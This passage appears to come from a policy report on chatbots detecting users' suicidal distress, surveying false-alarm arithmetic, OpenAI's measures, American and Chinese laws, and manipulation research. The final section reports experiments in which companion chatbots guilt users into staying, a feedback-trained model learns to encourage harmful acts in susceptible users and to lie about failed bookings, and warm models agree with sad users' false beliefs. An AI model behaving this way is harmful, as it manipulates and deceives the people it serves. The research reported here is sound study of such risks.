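| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

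The newsletter Platformer welcomed the figures and hoped for an update within six months or a year. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, although it has described several new safety measures since then. It is therefore unclear whether distress among users has become more or less common, or whether the changes to ChatGPT affected it.

### Why most flags could be wrong

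When a condition is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point about detecting distress in ChatGPT conversations, which it compares to testing for a rare disease.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people use ChatGPT in a week and that 0.15% of them, or 1,500, show real signs of suicidal planning or intent. Assume that a detector catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (OpenAI has not given these error rates; they are invented for the example.) The detector finds 1,425 of the 1,500 people and misses 75. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are right is

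1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 0.125

or about one in eight.

In this example, the detector would flag 1.14% of all users, over seven times the true rate. OpenAI's published figure of 0.15% therefore can't be the raw output of a detector this inaccurate. Either OpenAI's measurements produce far fewer false alarms, or the company corrects for them.

With seven false alarms for every true one, a response does more good than harm only if its average benefit to a person in danger is more than seven times its average harm to a person flagged by mistake. A gentler reply easily meets this condition, because it might lead the person in danger to call a crisis line and might only seem a little patronising to the other seven. Some responses do harm, such as when ChatGPT refuses a nurse's legitimate question about overdoses, but the harm is usually small and the user can explain.

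A call to the police is very different because officers might arrive at the home of someone who was writing a play, frighten the family and perhaps take the person to hospital against their will. The benefit is also less certain, since a police visit could make a real crisis worse. Few people would accept seven such visits to reach one person in danger. An alert to a friend falls in between. A mistaken one may lead only to an awkward phone call, but it could be dangerous if the recipient is a violent partner or a parent from whom a teenager is hiding something.

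Before involving anyone else, an operator can reduce false alarms by having people review the flags or by limiting alerts to users who asked for them, a group that probably has a higher share of people at risk. The table shows how much each might help, assuming that reviewers confirm 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, and that 3% of the people who sign up are at risk.

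| Who receives an alert, per 1,000,000 users | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone whom the detector flags | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Everyone whom the detector flags and a reviewer confirms | 1,283 | 499 | 72% |
| Everyone flagged in a group where 3% are at risk | 28,500 | 9,700 | 75% |

Human review raises the share of correct alerts from 12% to 72%, but misses another 142 people. It may work less well in practice, because a reviewer reads the same ambiguous words as the software and may make the same mistake. It would also be very expensive. With a billion users, the detector would produce about 11.4 million flags a week, and at five minutes per flag OpenAI would need roughly 24,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up. OpenAI must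 therefore send reviewers only a small share of what a detector like this would flag, and the smaller that share, the more people in danger it will miss.

### The case for detecting distress

The most important reason for ChatGPT to detect distress is that a suicidal person may tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former policy analyst who died by suicide. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, but she did not tell them, her therapist or her best friend about the suicidal thoughts she had described to ChatGPT.

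Detection could also help people who do not realise that they are unwell. Fortune (2025) reports that a man named Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion that developed in conversation with ChatGPT. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him escape it. During the delusion he would have had little reason to look for a crisis line, but an assistant that noticed the delusion early could at least have stopped encouraging it.

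Companies also have a legal reason to detect distress. According to PolitiFact, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 and called ChatGPT his "suicide coach". Seven other parties sued that November over deaths and other harm. In June 2026 several American states demanded information from the company about its users' safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Some governments now require certain chatbots to detect suicidal users.

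A company is much more likely to be sued over a death it failed to prevent than over a thousand unnecessary alerts, so it has an incentive to flag too many people. This pressure does not by itself show that detection works. OpenAI's published tests measure whether ChatGPT's replies follow the company's guidelines, not whether fewer users harm themselves. Measuring self-harm would be hard, since OpenAI rarely learns what happens after a conversation ends, and a trial that withheld help from some suicidal users would be unethical. But OpenAI could compare different kinds of help, or ask the people who received an alert whether it was correct and useful.

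Some evidence suggests that people at risk want this kind of help. NPR interviewed the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs support groups for people with suicidal thoughts. In focus groups, these people said they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. They have already asked others for help, though, so their view may not be typical.

### Objections to detecting distress

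One objection is that detection involves surveillance. Software has to analyse everyone's messages to find the 0.15%, and human reviewers read some of the most private ones. A woman who used to do this work told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that it felt like reading people's diaries for a living.

Defenders can argue that the user loses little privacy as long as the inference only changes the reply, because the assistant has to process every message anyway to answer it. This argument is convincing for implicit inference, but not when the system stores a note or a person reviews the conversation. OpenAI limits what the nominated contact sees, but reviewers need to see enough of the conversation to judge it, and the user cannot know in advance which of her messages they will read.

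People may also stop confiding in ChatGPT if they know it might tell someone. Someone like Rottenberg might have chosen ChatGPT because it would not tell her family. If she had expected an alert, she might have told nobody, and missed any encouragement the assistant could give her to seek help. NPR also quotes the psychologist Jennifer Lockman, who points out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden on others. She thinks people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact.

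The best answer to this objection is to let users choose. Trusted Contact is voluntary, and users are warned before an alert so that they can contact the person themselves. But a voluntary system misses people who never sign up, including many who have nobody to tell. No study appears to have measured how many users hide their distress because of such alerts, so it is hard to say whether a compulsory system would save more people than it would discourage from disclosing distress. Without that evidence, the voluntary version seems safer for adults. The balance may be different for children, since parents are responsible for their safety, although some children are in distress because of their parents.

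The system also harms people it flags by mistake. Human review and limits on what the contact receives both reduce this harm. Better detectors would help too, but some errors will remain because the same words can be a plan, a joke or a line from a novel. Setting the software to ignore fiction protects novelists but also gives suicidal users an easy way to avoid detection.

The hardest cases require a company to decide whether to call the police. In June 2025, according to The Decoder, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages, and some considered them a warning sign, but management decided not to inform the police. Months later, Van Rootselaar became the prime suspect in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Although the decision looks terrible in hindsight, far more people describe violence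 than commit it, and school shootings are much rarer than suicidal crises, so reporting every such user would produce an even higher proportion of false alarms than in the example above. The employees did have better evidence than a score, because they had read the messages.

### Comparison with the AI Act's safety exception

The AI Act's safety exception, which allows some emotion recognition at work and in schools, is a useful standard for judging ChatGPT's system. On the Commission's reading, the exception is irrelevant to typed messages. But its two main conditions are that the inference must be necessary and that nobody may reuse the data for other purposes, and these address much of what people fear about detection.

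ChatGPT's search for suicidal intent would probably meet the first condition in part. It is meant to protect life, and it is hard to think of a less intrusive way to notice a danger that someone reveals only in a chat. But necessity also depends on the response. Giving the user a crisis line number is less intrusive than alerting a relative, so an operator that alerts a relative would have to show why the number alone was not enough. Detecting emotional reliance is harder to justify because the Commission excludes general monitoring of well-being from the exception, and an assistant can encourage a lonely user to call a friend without recording that the user is lonely.

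OpenAI's rules for safety summaries resemble the second condition. The company describes the summaries as narrow in scope, temporary, and separate from ChatGPT's general memory and personalisation. But OpenAI set these limits itself and can change them, whereas an employer that relies on the exception must follow the law. The limits also cover only the summaries, not other records of a user's mood, such as ordinary memory notes. This gap matters more now that ChatGPT carries advertising.

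In the EU, the GDPR's limits on health data fill part of this gap. A user who nominates a contact could explicitly consent to a suicide-risk flag when she does so, but ChatGPT also checks the messages of people who have never heard of the feature for signs of suicide risk. A law that expressly allowed this detection and prohibited any other use of the result would give OpenAI a firmer basis for helping these users and would protect them better than a company's promise.

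## Laws that require or forbid chatbots to detect feelings: American states and China

Twelve American states and China require certain chatbots to detect when a user is suicidal. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions. New York requires detection, but from January 2027 it will also restrict how a chatbot may use what it detects about a child's feelings. All these laws apply to typed words, because none depends on biometric data.

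### The Illinois ban in therapy

The Illinois General Assembly unanimously passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (*Public Act 104-0054*) in 2025. Section 20(b)(4) forbids licensed professionals to let artificial intelligence "detect emotions or mental states", even if the client consents. The clause does not specify a kind of input, so it covers any program that infers a client's mood, whether from her emails or her face.

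The ban applies to psychologists, social workers, counsellors and several other professions that the state licenses to provide therapy, but not to physicians. A psychiatrist may therefore use software that a psychologist may not. The EU's AI Act takes almost the reverse approach, banning emotion recognition at work and in schools but making an exception for medical purposes.

The act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. It gives no separate reason for banning detection. An obvious drawback of the ban is that a psychologist may not use a program that checks clients' messages between sessions for signs of suicidal intent, however well it works. The best defence of the ban is probably that a client in therapy already has a trained person who can ask how she feels, whereas someone who confides in a chatbot late at night may have no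 one.

It is unclear how the ban applies to note-taking software. The act allows AI to prepare therapy notes if the professional takes full responsibility for them and, where the software records or transcribes the session, the client has agreed in writing. The software can presumably write down a client's statement that "I've been furious all week", but if it writes "client seemed angry", it has arguably detected an emotion. A language model probably estimates the client's feelings to some degree in either case, so a strict reading of "detect" would prohibit the note-taking that the act expressly permits. It makes more sense to read the ban as covering only explicit inference, such as a label or score.

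The act also bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. In *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, the blogger levon003 (2025) considers this the law's central provision. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. Religious counselling and peer support need a human provider by definition, so a chatbot could rely only on the self-help exemption.

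The ban on detecting emotions does not apply to the operator of a general-purpose assistant, because the operator is not a licensed professional. OpenAI may therefore search an Illinois user's messages for signs of distress, although her psychologist may not. It is less clear whether the assistant provides therapy when it comforts her, because the act defines therapy to include services that "improve" someone's mental health.

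The state's professional regulator can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each one. In the regulator's announcement of the act (IDFPR, 2025), Kyle Hillman of the National Association of Social Workers' Illinois branch praises the law for strengthening oversight without preventing innovation. Violations may be hard to find, because the act requires professionals to tell clients about AI only when it helps with a recorded or transcribed session. If a psychologist runs a client's emails through a mood detector, the client might never know.

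*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts at least eight state laws that deal only with mental-health chatbots, including those of Illinois, Nevada and Utah. It describes these laws mainly as restrictions on chatbots that present themselves as mental health professionals.

### What the companion chatbot laws require

By September 2026, twelve American states had laws on companion chatbots. According to Tobey and colleagues, all twelve laws require operators to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer them to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about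 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

New York's companion law, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), states this duty most directly. It bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address such expressions. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline. The law does not require the operator to tell a parent, involve a human reviewer or keep a record.

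Under California's SB 243, also from 2025, a companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator has a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, according to a summary published by the news organisation CalMatters. The operator must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the report must include the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

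The report that SB 243 requires may not contain personal information about users, but the operator has to count its referrals. An assistant that answered a suicidal user more gently and mentioned a hotline, without recording it, would not meet this requirement. The law therefore pushes operators from implicit to explicit inference, although a counter that is not linked to any account would meet the requirement.

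The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because an operator could double it just by lowering its detection threshold. To improve the quality of detection, the California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and it lets people injured by a violation sue the operator. Hawaii also requires evidence-based methods. Neither standard specifies how many false alarms are acceptable.

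The New York law and SB 243 both apply to what users express, which is narrower than what they feel. "I want to die" clearly triggers the duties, but "I can't cope with this any more" probably does not unless something else in the conversation suggests suicide. Tobey and colleagues report that some other states' laws also cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require stronger measures for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, the operator must use clinical expertise to decide what more the chatbot should do for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

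These laws differ in whether they cover general-purpose assistants. Most are limited to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with products marketed as companions, such as Replika. New York's 2025 law excludes systems used primarily for research, technical assistance or efficiency, according to the business association EACCNY. ChatGPT's operator could rely on that exclusion, but it fits poorly when a user talks to ChatGPT every night about her loneliness. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid most of this difficulty by covering any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business uses and other narrow functions.

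Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may end up keeping sensitive mental health information to comply with SB 243. The law requires operators to make referrals and count them, not to keep a file on each user. But an operator that expects lawsuits has a reason to keep such files, so that it can later prove what its chatbot noticed and did. A limit on how long operators may keep these records would better address the privacy concern.

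### New York's restrictions for minors

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed bill S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text that the legislature passed, lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not offer to anyone under 18. Some of the bans cover dangers such as promoting suicide, sexual content and encouraging a child to keep secrets. Others restrict how a chatbot may talk about feelings or use what it knows about them.

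The chatbot must not suggest that it is alive, has human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. It could therefore tell an upset child "that sounds very hard", but "it breaks my heart to hear that" would be risky. It also must not make emotional appeals, or offer personal opinions even if the child asks for them.

The bill also prohibits flattery. Its first version, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), prohibited flattery or sycophancy only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The final text dropped that condition and does not define flattery. Telling a student that her weak essay is brilliant would break the rule, while accurate praise presumably would not, though a chatbot would need good judgement to comply.

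The chatbot also may not ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or comment on them except in direct response to what the user wrote. If a boy asks for help with algebra and the chatbot infers from his clipped sentences that he is miserable, it may not ask what is wrong. It arguably could ask if he added "I hate my life", because the question would then be a direct response.

The strictest limit bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or well-being, or other personal matters, that it acquired from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she is lonely, it may not use this on Tuesday to keep her talking. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to keep sensitive information about children's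 health. However, the text forbids using the information and contains no general duty to delete it.

None of the twelve items prohibits inferring emotions, so an assistant may infer that a child is sad and choose a gentler tone. S9051B restricts what the assistant says about the inference and how long it can use what the child confided.

### Whether S9051B covers general-purpose assistants

S9051B covers general-purpose assistants, although it uses the word "companion". It applies to any generative AI system that users can write or speak to and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses". The first version called such a system an "advanced chatbot". The legislature changed the name but kept the definition, adding that the definition is not limited to companions as the 2025 law defines them.

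The exceptions are narrow. Customer service chatbots and tools for research, technical assistance or efficiency are exempt only if they cannot answer questions about anything else. Systems that businesses use internally are also exempt. ChatGPT and Claude answer questions on almost any topic, so the exception for research tools does not cover them.

The restrictions also affect many adults, because an operator may offer the twelve features only after confirming by an approved method that the user is not a minor, and the user's own word does not count. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that this in effect requires age checks, whereas most companion laws protect minors only when the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18. Adults who refuse the check will get the children's version. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification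 or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the age data afterwards.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. The first version also let injured individuals sue, but the legislature removed that right.

### Objections to New York's approach

Trade groups opposed the bill mainly because they considered it too broad and vague. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), Kyle Sepe of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the bill's subjective definitions would discourage beneficial AI for young people, that it should cover only children under 13, and that it conflicts with the state's 2025 law. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered tutoring programs, language-learning apps and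 shopping assistants, which it said do not pose the dangers of a companion chatbot.

Supporters can point out that S9051B removes certain features but still lets teenagers use chatbots, such as a tutor that does not flatter them or pretend to be their friend. In response to some complaints, the legislature dropped a proposed ban on chatbots calling themselves "I" and added the exception for narrow research and efficiency tools. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that lawmakers had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) also supports the bill, which the sponsors wrote with the attorney general.

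The bill's vagueness is a problem even if one accepts its purpose. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Language models generate answers partly at random, so an operator cannot guarantee that none will sound flattering. Because each violation could bring a penalty, operators might find it cheapest to exclude teenagers altogether. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, reports an industry warning that teenagers could lose access to tutoring tools. The attorney general could reduce this risk with regulations that give examples of permitted and prohibited answers.

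California took a different approach in its second chatbot law, signed in September 2026. Gluck describes it as a child-safety framework that bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires testing, independent audits and better parental controls. Auditors could examine a chatbot's behaviour across thousands of conversations. This may suit systems with variable answers better than a list of prohibited sentences, though a list gives parents a specific violation to cite in a complaint.

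A more serious objection to the twelve-hour limit is that memory can be used to protect a child as well as to exploit her. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. Read literally, S9051B would prohibit using them this way for minors in New York, because they rely on old information about mental health.

S9051B also provides that it does not override the 2025 companion law, so operators covered by that law must still make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. An operator could argue that reasonable efforts include remembering earlier warning signs. A court might reply that the operator can comply with both laws by checking only the current conversation. If ChatGPT falls outside the 2025 law because people use it primarily for research and technical help, its operator cannot rely on that law. New York would then limit how the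 assistant uses a child's feelings without requiring it to detect suicidal thoughts.

### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI services on 27 December 2025. The final version, the Interim Measures, came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, summarises it article by article.

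The scope of the draft caused much debate. It covered AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with people, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted could mean only companions or virtually all chatbots. The narrower final text covers services that offer *ongoing* emotional interaction, and excludes customer service, work assistants, education and similar uses if they do not involve such interaction. The rules therefore don't apply to a general-purpose assistant when it answers tax questions, but may apply if its operator designs it to be a confidant.

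The draft rules in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) contained an unusually explicit duty to infer feelings. Article 11 required providers to be able to recognise the user's state and assess the user's emotions and dependence on the service. If a user explicitly stated a plan for suicide, a human had to take over the conversation.

The final measures contain neither the general duty to assess emotions nor the human takeover, as the complete Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) shows. Providers must instead identify safety risks to users promptly, while protecting their privacy. What they must do next depends on what they find:

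| What the provider discovers | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Extreme emotional swings | Produce calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| A clear threat to life or health, such as an attempt at suicide, or a major financial loss | Intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Display a prominent reminder that the content comes from AI |

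A provider would have a weak case for acting only on what it happens to discover, because the duty to identify safety risks comes first, and providers must also submit safety assessments that cover how they recognise users in extreme situations. The state news agency Xinhua (2026) and Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, both describe the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress. The change from the draft still matters for privacy, because a provider no longer has to estimate every user's mood continuously if it can recognise dangerous situations in some other way.

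Removing the human takeover is harder to defend, because an automatic system may now contact a user's mother without anyone having read the conversation. Requiring the danger to be clear should prevent some false alarms, but not all.

Article 8 of China's rules also bars these services from using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Nor may the services flatter or indulge users so much that they cause emotional dependence and damage real relationships. These bans protect adults as well as children, and they apply whether or not the service inferred the user's feelings. Under Article 10, providers may not aim to control users' psychology or replace their social lives.

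The measures also bar providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and require a parent's consent before providers offer other human-like services to a child under 14. Providers must set up a minor mode in which guardians can receive safety alerts. For users of any age, the measures restrict sharing conversations with third parties and using sensitive personal data to train models. They do not expressly bar providers from using information gathered for safety for other purposes, although China's general privacy law also applies.

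### How companies and critics responded to China's rules

According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, Doubao and Qwen responded to China's AI companion rules by shutting down user-created characters with about ten days' notice. The two platforms have about 345 million and 166 million monthly users, respectively. Tencent's Yuanbao had already shut down its user-created characters. All three kept their general-purpose assistants. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

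The companies thus removed the products most obviously built for attachment, but users who confide in an ordinary assistant may see little change. Just Security criticises the rules for leaving "sustained emotional interaction" vague and for not making dependence a separate category in the safety assessment. It also notes that smaller apps kept running, so users may move to them. It still argues that dependence is worth regulating, even if the line is hard to draw.

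董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the definitions unclear and object that the measures use a single standard to identify vulnerable people. They propose also considering users' mental condition. This would protect a depressed 40-year-old, who falls outside the current categories of minors and elderly people, but providers would have to find out who is depressed. To do that, they would need to infer more about users' emotions and keep more sensitive records.

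Other disagreements are about how far the law should go. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with the New York and California laws of 2025. According to 辛, the American laws let adults decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. The American approach respects the choice of an adult who knowingly prefers a chatbot's company, but does little for one who becomes dependent without ever mentioning suicide. China's approach can help that person, but it also lets the state decide which relationships are healthy. The Chinese measures also require training data to reflect "core socialist values", so not all of their requirements are about users' well-being.

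China checks services before launch, while American states mostly rely on lawsuits and penalties afterwards. China's fines are smaller, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone is harmed. The threat of suspension probably matters more to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

### One assistant and a distressed 16-year-old

Suppose a 16-year-old tells a chat assistant on Monday that she wants to die, then opens a new conversation on Tuesday to ask for help with her chemistry homework. What the assistant is legally required to do depends on where she lives.

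| Law | Monday evening | Tuesday evening |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, if the assistant counts as a companion | Refer her to a crisis service and count the referral | No new referral unless she expresses such thoughts again |
| New York's 2025 law, if the assistant counts as a companion | Detect the suicidal thoughts and refer her to a crisis service | Detect any new expression of such thoughts |
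| New York's S9051B | Respond to her distress without claiming to feel sad or to be her friend | Do not use what she confided on Monday, and do not ask unprompted how she feels |
| China's measures, if the service offers ongoing emotional interaction | Offer help and contact her guardian or emergency contact | Keep looking for safety risks and signs of dependence |
| The Illinois act | Her psychologist may not use AI to detect her emotions | The same |

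On Monday, one assistant could satisfy all the rules that apply to its operator by telling her that it takes what she wrote seriously, giving her a crisis line number and, in China, alerting her guardian. The American laws discussed here do not prohibit such an alert, but they generally do not require one. China allows the provider to alert an emergency contact instead, which helps if she is afraid of her parents and was able to name someone else.

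The Illinois act creates a conflict only when a therapist is involved. If a user's psychologist in Chicago arranged to receive the assistant's distress alerts as part of treatment, the psychologist would arguably be allowing AI to detect the user's mental state and could be fined. The user's aunt could receive the same alerts without breaking the act, although she isn't trained to respond to them.

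Suppose that on Tuesday the homework question is about how a common painkiller damages the liver. An assistant that remembers Monday's conversation would check that she is safe before answering, but in New York it would have to answer as if she had never mentioned suicide. Oregon's duty to do more for someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts may require the assistant to remember, since otherwise it cannot tell that a crisis is her second. China's duty to respond to signs of dependence is easier to reconcile with New York's limit, because a provider can measure hours of use without using anything she confided.

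An operator can comply with each law by changing the assistant's behaviour according to the user's age and location. The assistant could remember warning signs in Oregon and ignore them after twelve hours in New York. A single version for every country would have to follow the strictest rule on each point, and would probably still not comply with Oregon's law. New York could remove most of the conflict by adding an exception to its twelve-hour limit that lets an assistant use what a child confided earlier, but only to respond to a risk to the child's life.

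## Experiments on whether knowing a user's feelings enables manipulation

New York's twelve-hour limit reflects a fear that a chatbot that knows a child is lonely can use this to keep her talking. The fear is reasonable but combines several claims, and people often cite an experiment that supports one of them as if it supported them all.

The companion chatbot that offers a lonely user a more expensive subscription at two in the morning illustrates the steps from inference to harm:

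1. The chatbot infers that she is lonely.
2. Her loneliness makes her easier to influence.
3. The chatbot adapts what it says, or when it says it, to her loneliness.
4. She buys something that is against her interests and that she would otherwise have refused.

Inferring a user's feelings enables manipulation only if the chatbot uses the inference to decide what to do and the feeling affects how the user responds. Suppose a chatbot infers late one evening that a user is lonely and offers her a subscription, which she buys. If she would have bought it in a cheerful mood too, her loneliness made no difference. If the chatbot makes the same offer to everyone at that hour, it has not used its estimate of her feelings, and a rule against inferring them would not stop the offer.

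Manipulation can be untargeted, with every user treated the same way. Targeting can emerge from training, when a model learns to treat susceptible users differently without being told to. An operator can also target people deliberately by instructing the model to exploit information about them.

### Emotional appeals that need no inference

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "It's time for me to head out". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps and classified them by hand.

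In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others implied that they would suffer if the user left. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

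To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| The chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
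| It needs the user and begs her to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| The user is leaving too early | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| It demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| It grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people chatting longer than a friendly goodbye did. The promise of one more thing made people curious, and the more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back. According to participants' ratings, the messages that seemed designed to cause guilt did not work through guilt. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and many people were just being polite.

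This is good evidence that emotional pressure changes what people do, but the chatbot did not need to know how anyone felt. Everyone in a group got the same sentence. The chatbot only had to recognise a goodbye, which the user had typed. Nor did it need a long relationship, since the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. (An extra 80 seconds is hardly a serious harm, though the same trick every night might cost someone a lot of sleep.)

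Other experiments also suggest that a model can influence people without reading them well. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports that a chatbot's fixed attitude affected how people behaved. A pessimistic chatbot appeared effective at drawing donations, though it had some negative emotional effect on the donors. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's model o3 with human persuaders. In an open-ended task, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and the humans 45%. But in a stricter task, where o3 had to work out for itself which information its target was missing, it did no better than chance.

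*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found that people were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt. This is a correlation, and the models may have used such appeals mostly on people who were already resisting. Still, counting the manipulative sentences in a model's replies is a poor way to measure how much it influences people.

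### Targeting that emerges from training

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some of them approved when the chatbot encouraged them. The background text about these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the text about the others implied that they made their own decisions.

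Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else sensible advice. In a simplified version, the 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% approve only of responsible advice. A chatbot that advises everyone responsibly then gets 98% approval, while one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can get 100%, so the training rewards it for finding the susceptible users, whatever its developer intended.

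Unlike the goodbye messages, this strategy depends on inferring something about the individual. It is also hard to notice. When 2% of the training users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired with a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings. With the filter, the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking at all.

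The susceptible users differed from the others in a lasting trait, not in how they felt that day. A model could presumably learn to use distress as a cue in the same way, but the experiment did not test this. It also involved no real people, and real users do not provide a paragraph describing their character. However, the targeting persisted when the text no longer described the susceptible users as gullible, and larger models from another family also learned harmful behaviour from user feedback.

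A developer can also make a model respond badly to sadness without rewarding anything harmful. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers, including some about medicine and conspiracy theories.

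On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user also expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example, a user writes that she feels down and believes the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one says it is sorry she feels down and agrees that the Earth is flat. To check whether warmth caused the extra errors, the researchers trained three of the models on blunt versions of the same replies. Those models stayed about as accurate as before, and one improved.

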